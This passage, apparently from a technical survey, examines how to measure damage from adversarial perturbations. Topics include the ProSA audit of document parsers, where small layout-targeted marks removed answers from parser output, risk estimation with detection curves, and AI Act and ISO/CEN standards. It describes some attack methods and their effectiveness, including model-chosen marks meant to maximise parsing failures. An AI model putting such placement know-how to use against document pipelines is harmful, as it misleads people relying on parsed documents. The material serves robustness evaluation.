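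Chen and colleagues compared a structural probe, a mark aimed at the page's layout, with a plain erasure of almost the same area and with a very large erasure. The last column of the table shows the points lost divided by the area covered.

| Mark | Page covered | Points lost, MinerU | Points lost, PP-StructureV3 | Points lost per 1% of the page, MinerU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small erasure | 0.10% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 |
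| Structural probe | 0.11% | 7.3 | 5.5 | 66 |
| Large erasure | 16.61% | 24.7 | 25.2 | 1.5 |

The large erasure does the most absolute damage, and the structural probe has by far the highest efficiency. The small erasure also has higher efficiency than the large one, although it eliminated about four correct answers out of 975 and the large one eliminated about 240.

The first two rows give the fairest comparison in the audit because their areas are nearly equal. The structural probe did 18 times as much damage to MinerU's score as the small erasure. Part of that gap may come from the kind of mark as well as its position. When two other language models answered the same questions using MinerU's text, the probe lowered their scores by 6.1 and 7.5 points more than the small erasure did, close to the original gap of 6.9.

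This test also addresses the problem of merged blocks, because merging paragraphs alone would leave the answers in the text. After the probe, 13.7% of the answers were missing from MinerU's output and 12.2% from PP-StructureV3's, compared with 1.1% and 2.3% after the small erasure.

The retrieval results add less information. Chen and colleagues split each page's text into passages of about 400 characters and checked whether any of the five that best matched a question contained the answer. With a keyword search on MinerU's text, the success rate was 94.6% for clean pages, 93.8% after the small erasure and 81.0% after the probe. The 13.6-point drop between clean pages and the probe is almost exactly the share of missing answers. The search covered only the question's own page, and five passages may make up much of that page's text, so the results mostly repeat the finding that some answers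 had vanished.

### Choosing which pages to check

A user with a limited budget might want to recheck only the pages most likely to cause errors. Chen and colleagues simulated this with the 349 pages that carried the structural probe. They ranked the pages by each measure, replaced the parser's output for the top 35 with the clean output, and calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

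recovery = (score after replacement − score with the probe) / (clean score − score with the probe)

A random 10% of pages recovers about 10% on average. In the table, "passages found" is the share of questions for which a keyword search returned the passage supporting the answer.

| Task and parser | Ranked by footprint | Ranked by share of blocks touched | Ranked by block loss |
|---|---|---|---|
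| Exact answers, MinerU | 4.2% | 9.9% | 35.2% |
| Exact answers, PP-StructureV3 | 3.7% | 24.1% | 64.8% |
| Passages found, MinerU | 4.2% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| Passages found, PP-StructureV3 | 2.3% | 16.5% | 32.3% |

Block loss is clearly useful for finding pages that lead to wrong answers, but for passages found with MinerU it is only slightly better than chance. Footprint was at a disadvantage in this test because these marks all came from one condition, which covered 0.11% of the page on average and probably left little variation in area to rank by.

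Another drawback of block loss is that calculating it requires the parser's output for the unmarked page, and anyone who has that output can use it instead of the output for the marked page. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend block loss for auditing and for checking new versions of a parser, but not for screening incoming documents. An auditor can calculate the share of blocks touched before running the parser on the marked page, because it depends only on the clean layout and the position of the mark.

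Chen and colleagues repeated the matched-area test on a third parser, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which is built around a vision-language model. On 80 pages with 221 questions, block loss was 5.6 percentage points higher with the structural probe than with the small erasure (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 10.0). The share of missing answers was 2.3 points higher, or about five questions, but that interval included zero, as did both intervals for retrieval. On the same pages, the gap in missing answers was 12.7 points for MinerU and 11.8 for PP-StructureV3. They call the third parser's downstream results inconclusive.

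They also decline to rank the parsers by robustness. Each parser's block loss is measured against its own clean output, and parsers divide pages differently. MinerU found 12,117 blocks on the 1,000 pages and PP-StructureV3 found 16,383, so one lost block is about a twelfth of an average page for MinerU and a sixteenth for PP-StructureV3.

### Which policy does the most damage?

The table gives MinerU's results from the second phase. The last column, which is not in the published table, is average block loss divided by average footprint.

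| Policy | Footprint | Blocks touched | Block loss | CER | Published efficiency | Average loss / average footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.035 | 0.357 | 0.088 | 0.226 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Rule-based | 0.005 | 0.352 | 0.077 | 0.245 | 23.8 | 15 |
| Language model with hints | 0.006 | 0.182 | 0.068 | 0.177 | 16.0 | 11 |
| Language model without hints | 0.008 | 0.145 | 0.058 | 0.209 | 12.2 | 7 |
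| Vision-language model | 0.003 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.176 | 25.3 | 19 |

A different policy ranks first on each measure. The random policy causes the highest block loss, the rule-based policy causes the highest CER, and the vision-language model has the highest efficiency. But the vision-language model also causes the lowest block loss and the lowest CER, so an auditor who reported only efficiency would rank the least damaging policy as the strongest.

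The rule-based policy gives the best evidence that placement matters. It covers a seventh of the area the random policy does, yet its block loss is only slightly lower and its CER slightly higher. For PP-StructureV3, the two policies tie on block loss at 0.077, and their CERs are 0.230 and 0.227. The published table has no confidence intervals, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The hints given to the language model made no consistent difference. For MinerU, they raised block loss from 0.058 to 0.068 but lowered CER from 0.209 to 0.177. For PP-StructureV3, both measures barely changed.

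All five policies draw from the same set of marks, but the set contains both hairlines and erasures of a quarter of the page, so a policy that chooses a mark also chooses its size. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the shared set to attribute the differences between policies to "targeting logic rather than attack strength". The random policy's average footprint is 3.5% of the page, about 12 times the vision-language model's. Rectangular erasures cover between 3% and 25% of the page, averaging 14%. If the random policy puts one mark on each page and picks a rectangle one time in nine, rectangles alone contribute 1.6 of those 3.5 percentage points.

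The table therefore can't show which policy would do the most damage at equal area. Showing that would require a matched design, in which every policy covers the same area on each page.

The policies also had different goals. The prompt with hints told the language model to maximise parsing failures, while the prompt without hints asked for a realistic mark that would test the parser's response. No policy used the parser's output to make another attempt, so the vision-language model's low damage is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve with the same model.

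### Checking the efficiency figures

The published efficiencies do not match the ratios in the table's last column, and rounding can't explain the difference. The vision-language model's footprint is printed as 0.003, so the unrounded value lies between 0.0025 and 0.0035. That puts its ratio between 16 and 23, below the published efficiency of 25.3.

The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues averaged the efficiencies of individual pages. The averaging method affects how large the benefit of targeting appears. The vision-language model is 2.3 times as efficient as the random policy by the published figures, but more than seven times as efficient by the ratio of averages. For PP-StructureV3, the language model with hints is barely more efficient than the random policy in the published table (9.4 against 9.1), but the ratio of averages gives 7.0 against 2.2.

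*RoDLA* (2024), an earlier benchmark of layout models, has a score similar to ProSA's efficiency. It divides a model's degradation under a perturbation by a measure of the perturbation's effect, then averages the ratios over severity levels and 12 types of perturbation. The score is used to compare models, with a lower score meaning a more robust model, whereas ProSA's efficiency is used to compare policies. Both are sensitive to small denominators because they are averages of ratios.

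Dividing by blocks touched instead of area changes the order of the policies again. For MinerU, the average block loss divided by the average share of blocks touched is 0.45 for the vision-language model, 0.40 and 0.37 for the language model without and with hints, 0.25 for the random policy and 0.22 for the rule-based policy. The rule-based policy drops from second place by area to last, because its thin marks cover little area but touch almost as many blocks as the random policy's much larger ones.

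Chen and colleagues advise readers to interpret efficiency together with absolute damage. Together, the two measures show that the vision-language model's marks do a lot of damage for their small size, but that the random and rule-based policies do more damage overall.

### Errors that the audit can miss

Block loss and CER weight every character equally. In *ParseBench-2*, a benchmark from the document-software company LlamaIndex, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that a wrong digit may barely change the score of a long page. One of their examples is an amount that changes from $4,200 to $4,700. In a 300-character block, this error gives a CER of 0.3%, and ProSA counts the block as intact. ProSA would still count the block as intact if it contained only the amount, because five of the six characters are unchanged.

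Their alternative starts with people deciding how serious each type of error is. A critical error, one that can mislead a reader, must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. A major error, such as a visible gap, must cost at least five. A harmless difference in formatting must cost nothing. The final score is

score = the lower of (content score, 100 − penalties for detected errors)

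If a parser recovers 99% of a page but makes errors with penalties of 15 points, the page scores 85.

Doulcet and colleagues made one known change at a time to correct outputs and checked whether the score fell by the required amount. For critical formatting errors, their measure met the requirement in 96% of cases, compared with 5% for the measure in their previous benchmark. They had tuned the new measure to meet these requirements, so a high figure is expected, and they chose the severity levels using their own judgement. Still, an auditor could use a score of this kind with ProSA's marks and policies, so that a lost invoice total counts for more than a lost page number.

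Some errors leave every character correct. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone has crossed out "ninety (90)" days and a $5,000 penalty and substituted sixty days and $2,000. The parser transcribes all the words but drops the strikethrough, so the text contains two deadlines and two penalties. A language model that read the result attributed the duplicates to drafting errors.

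One study tested ten systems, including PP-StructureV3 and an earlier version of MinerU, on 570 difficult documents. In documents where colour, underlining or strikethrough carries meaning, the average transcription accuracy was 82.9%, but a language model that used the transcripts answered only 52.8% of questions correctly. In documents with watermarks, transcription accuracy was 80.5% but the model answered 90.2% of questions correctly, because it could often work out damaged words from their context. The documents were not deliberately perturbed, but the results are independent evidence that character accuracy can overstate or understate how well a model can answer questions from a transcript.

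ProSA would miss the problem with the contract. If the parser drops the strikethrough from both the clean page and the marked one, the two outputs agree and the measured damage is zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors already present in the clean output.

A retrieval test may also miss it. Sun and colleagues compared the output of one parser, PaddleOCR-VL, with a perfect transcript of documents whose formatting carries meaning. With the parser's output, the share of necessary evidence retrieved was 10.6 points lower, and answer accuracy was 41.2 points lower. The search usually found the right passage, but the passage no longer showed which words the parties had crossed out.

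## Can damage be turned into a figure for risk?

A company that pays invoices automatically would want to know how likely an altered invoice is to mislead its document parser, and how much each mistake would cost. A norm measures only the change to the page, and block loss measures only the change to the parser's output, so neither gives the company those figures.

Risk combines the two missing figures:

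risk = probability of damage × size of damage

*prEN 18282* (2026), a draft European standard from CEN and CENELEC on the cybersecurity of AI systems, uses the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the two are multiplied, an attempt with a 2% chance of causing a €500 loss has a risk of €10. A yearly figure also requires an estimate of the number of attempts per year.

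Papers on attacks often use "risk" for only part of this product. Uesato and colleagues measure adversarial risk as the average worst-case loss within a budget. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) defines risk as a probability, without including cost. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, "severity" depends only on the size of the perturbation, so it also leaves out cost.

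### From a budget to a detection curve

In 2023, Klemenc and Trittenbach proposed a way to estimate the probability of damage. Both worked at neurocat, a Berlin company in the business of testing AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in the demand for such estimates. One of their examples is an upload filter that blocks copyrighted images. An attacker does damage only if a perturbed image fools the filter and nobody notices the perturbation:

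P(damage) = P(success) × P(unnoticed, given success)

For each image, the auditor runs every attack that a real attacker could use and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. The attacker in this model cannot test images on the detector, which may be a person, so assumes that smaller changes are less likely to be noticed.

Let d(x) be the size of that perturbation and Ψ(s) the probability that a perturbation of size s goes unnoticed. For n images, the estimate is

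probability of damage = (Ψ(d(x₁)) + Ψ(d(x₂)) + … + Ψ(d(xₙ))) / n

Images on which every attack fails add zero. Klemenc and Trittenbach call Ψ the "detection probability function", although it gives the probability of escaping detection. That probability should fall as perturbations grow, so their description of Ψ as non-decreasing must be a mistake.

An ordinary budget is the special case in which Ψ is 1 up to a size ε and 0 beyond it. The estimate then equals the share of images that an attack can spoil within ε. This would be right only if observers missed every perturbation up to ε and caught every larger one, so a curve that falls gradually is more realistic.

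To measure the curve, the auditor shows perturbed images to the detector, records which ones it catches and fits a falling curve to the results. Klemenc and Trittenbach sketch a fit with only 30 samples. They would measure one curve for each application, such as portrait photographs or violent images, and reuse it for every model in that application. Otherwise people would have to inspect a new set of images whenever the model changed.

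Which model looks safer can depend on the shape of the curve. Models A and B from the earlier example have robustness curves that cross. Their smallest harmful perturbations are 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 for A, and 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 for B.

| Chance of escaping notice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in a straight line from 1 at size 0 to 0 at size 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Falls in a straight line from 1 at size 0 to 0 at size 2 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

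Model A has the lower probability of damage if observers are attentive, and model B if they are not. The reason is that the estimate averages over the robustness curve. If Ψ falls from 1 to 0, then

1 − probability of damage = ∫ ρ(s) × (−Ψ′(s)) ds

where ρ(s) is robust accuracy at budget s. Each budget gets a weight equal to the slope of the detection curve at that point. The second line in the table gives every budget up to 2 the same weight, so it ranks the models in the same order as the area under their whole robustness curves.

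### The test on 200 images

Klemenc and Trittenbach compared four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 200 images. Three of the classifiers had been trained for robustness. They ran three attacks at eight budgets each, or 24 runs per image, and measured perturbation size in L-infinity.

| Model | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
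| Engstrom-Robust | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Engstrom-Robust looks safer than Rice-Overfit at 2/255 and less safe at 8/255. The probability of damage doesn't require choosing between these budgets, but it differs by only 0.01 between the two models, which is too small a difference on 200 images to show which one is safer. Their attack success rates differ by only eight images at 2/255 and 12 at 8/255.

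They also recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled each model on any image. Rice-Overfit came first by this measure, with 0.0012, less than a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Klemenc and Trittenbach reject the measure because it depends on a single image and tends towards zero as the sample grows. That makes it a poor way to compare models, but the weakest image still matters if attackers can choose what to upload. An attacker with a thousand copyrighted photographs would look for the weakest one, so the average over images understates this attacker's chances.

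### A score that depends on the other models

The CIFAR-10 test had no human detector. Klemenc and Trittenbach used a stand-in curve based on the models themselves:

Ψ(s) = 1 − average attack success rate at size s, over all the models compared

This assumes that a detector is about as sensitive to perturbations as the average model. The studies by Sharif and colleagues give little reason to expect that, since people and classifiers often disagree about perturbed images.

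With this curve, a model's score is the probability that a random image on that model needs a smaller perturbation than a random image on a randomly chosen model from the same group. Because the models are compared with each other, the scores in any group average about one half, or less if many comparisons are ties. The four in the table average 0.49. Four far more robust models could have the same scores, so Carmon-Semi's 0.33 does not mean that a third of attacks on it would cause damage.

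Adding a model to the group can even reverse the order of two others. If an auditor compares only models A and B, the stand-in gives A a score of 0.46 and B a score of 0.40, so B looks safer. Suppose the auditor adds a model C that fails at a perturbation of 0.5 on every image. A's score falls to 0.31 and B's stays at 0.40, so A now looks safer, although neither model has changed.

Klemenc and Trittenbach offer the stand-in only for comparing models, which is all it can support. An auditor still has to name the other models in the comparison.

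### What the estimate assumes

The formula treats perturbation size as the only thing that affects detection. Klemenc and Trittenbach accept that an observer may notice one perturbation and miss another of the same size, and require only that the curve be right on average. But a curve reused for several models has to be right on average for each of them. Shirian and colleagues found perturbations with the same L1 total whose largest single changes differed by a factor of almost 30, and a curve based on L1 would assign them the same chance of escaping notice.

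The estimate also depends on the attacks used. Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that it is unbiased, but only for the chosen set of attacks. Like other damage figures from attacks, it is only a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. An attacker who can query the detector may do better by searching directly for changes that the detector misses.

Finally, they hold the cost of damage constant, so the model with the lowest probability of damage always has the lowest risk. With unequal costs this can fail. Suppose an upload filter faces two kinds of attempt each month:

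| | Copyrighted photographs | Violent images |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 90 | 10 |
| Cost of each miss | €200 | €20,000 |
| Probability of damage, filter 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of damage, filter 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Filter 2 has a lower probability of damage over all 100 attempts than filter 1 (0.20 against 0.37), but its expected monthly loss is higher (€43,600 against €27,200) because it misses twice as many violent images.

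Even the expected loss doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A guaranteed loss of €1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million have the same expected value, but only the second could bankrupt a small firm.

### Adding severity and cost

Some recent work puts severity into the score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the risk of an attack as

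risk = probability that the attack succeeds × severity of the result

Severity can be measured in points or money, but the paper's robustness score requires a scale from 0 to 1, because the score is 1 minus the risk of the worst attack. For example, an attack that succeeds 40% of the time with a severity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.04, and one that succeeds 5% of the time with a severity of 0.9 has a risk of 0.045. The second attack has the higher risk, so the score is 0.955, and ten more weaknesses with a risk of 0.04 each would not change it. The paper also gives an alternative definition that adds up the risk over vulnerabilities, which would include those weaknesses.

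*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on a whole system, gets its severity figures from a questionnaire. It takes success rates from a dataset of documented attacks, giving more weight to cases that resemble the system being assessed. Digital attacks and physical ones, such as printed patches, have separate rates. Using existing data takes less effort than attacking the system, but success rates from other systems may not predict this system's vulnerability well.

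The formula for total impact in *FRAME* also appears to be reversed. *FRAME* describes a total that rises with the number and severity of impacts, but the formula multiplies (1 − score) over all the impacts, which gives a smaller result as they increase. With scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.4, and a third impact of 0.5 lowers it to 0.2. Subtracting the product from 1 would give 0.6 and 0.8, which matches the description.

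The resources an attack requires affect how likely someone is to attempt it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the success rate of attacks on language models against the computation the attacks use, and reports how much computation an attack needs to reach 50% success. This could help an operator judge which attackers have enough computing power for an attack, but it doesn't account for the victim's losses.

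The same work also divides the area under this curve by the largest amount of computation, and describes the result as risk per unit of computation. But dividing an area by its width gives an average height, so this figure is the average success rate over the range. If every step of an attack took ten times as much computation, the figure would not change.

Most cost estimates rest on judgement, as do the error penalties that Doulcet and colleagues set for document parsers. Repeating the calculation with a range of plausible costs can show whether the ranking of the models changes.

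### What the AI Act requires

The law gives operators little guidance on these choices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples. It does not specify a norm, perturbation budget or measure of damage, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use, but the article has no equivalent requirement for robustness.

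*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. Machine-learning researchers usually use "robustness" for resistance to both, but Article 15 of the Act covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another, under cybersecurity. A test with random sensor noise is therefore mainly relevant to the first paragraph, and a search for the most harmful perturbation to the second.

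None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to start them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

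### What the standards require

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. The international bodies ISO and IEC are publishing a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) surveys the methods, and part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove robustness properties. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO/IEC listed the vote on it as closed.

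The draft of part 3 (ISO/IEC (2025)) comes closest to naming a measure. It suggests measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", which is the fixed-budget problem again. It gives no norm and no number. For robustness in general, it describes several measures with pass marks:

- the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions
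- the share of robustness tests that the system fails
- the probability that a perturbation makes the system violate a stated requirement

The assessor must set each pass mark in advance, according to the task, the setting and existing good practice. The draft allows estimates of the smallest harmful perturbation to be used for comparing models, but not for assessing a single model in absolute terms. None of the formulas includes cost, though it may influence the pass marks and how often the operator repeats the tests.

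European standards will matter more for compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards can carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a provider who follows such a standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

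The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the furthest along of the three. DIN (2026), the German standards body, gave the public until 15 July 2026 to comment on it. In the draft, CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but their definition sets no limit on its size. The draft has separate clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria.

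The robustness standard is further behind. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures in October 2025 to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026. At that time accuracy and robustness shared one draft, on which comments closed in January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* from the Serbian standards body (ISS, 2025). They are now separate projects, and work on the robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026, according to the entry for part 5 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

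For now, providers have to choose their own budgets and measures. A single budget for every system would make little sense, because perturbations to camera images, contracts and pressure-sensor readings are measured in different units. But this freedom lets a provider pick a test on which its system does well. For example, the maker of Engstrom-Robust could report its result at 2/255, and the maker of Rice-Overfit could report at 8/255. The ISO/IEC draft calls for developers to describe and justify the type and intensity of the perturbations at the start of a project. That makes it harder to choose a budget after seeing the results, but a developer can still choose a small one from the beginning.
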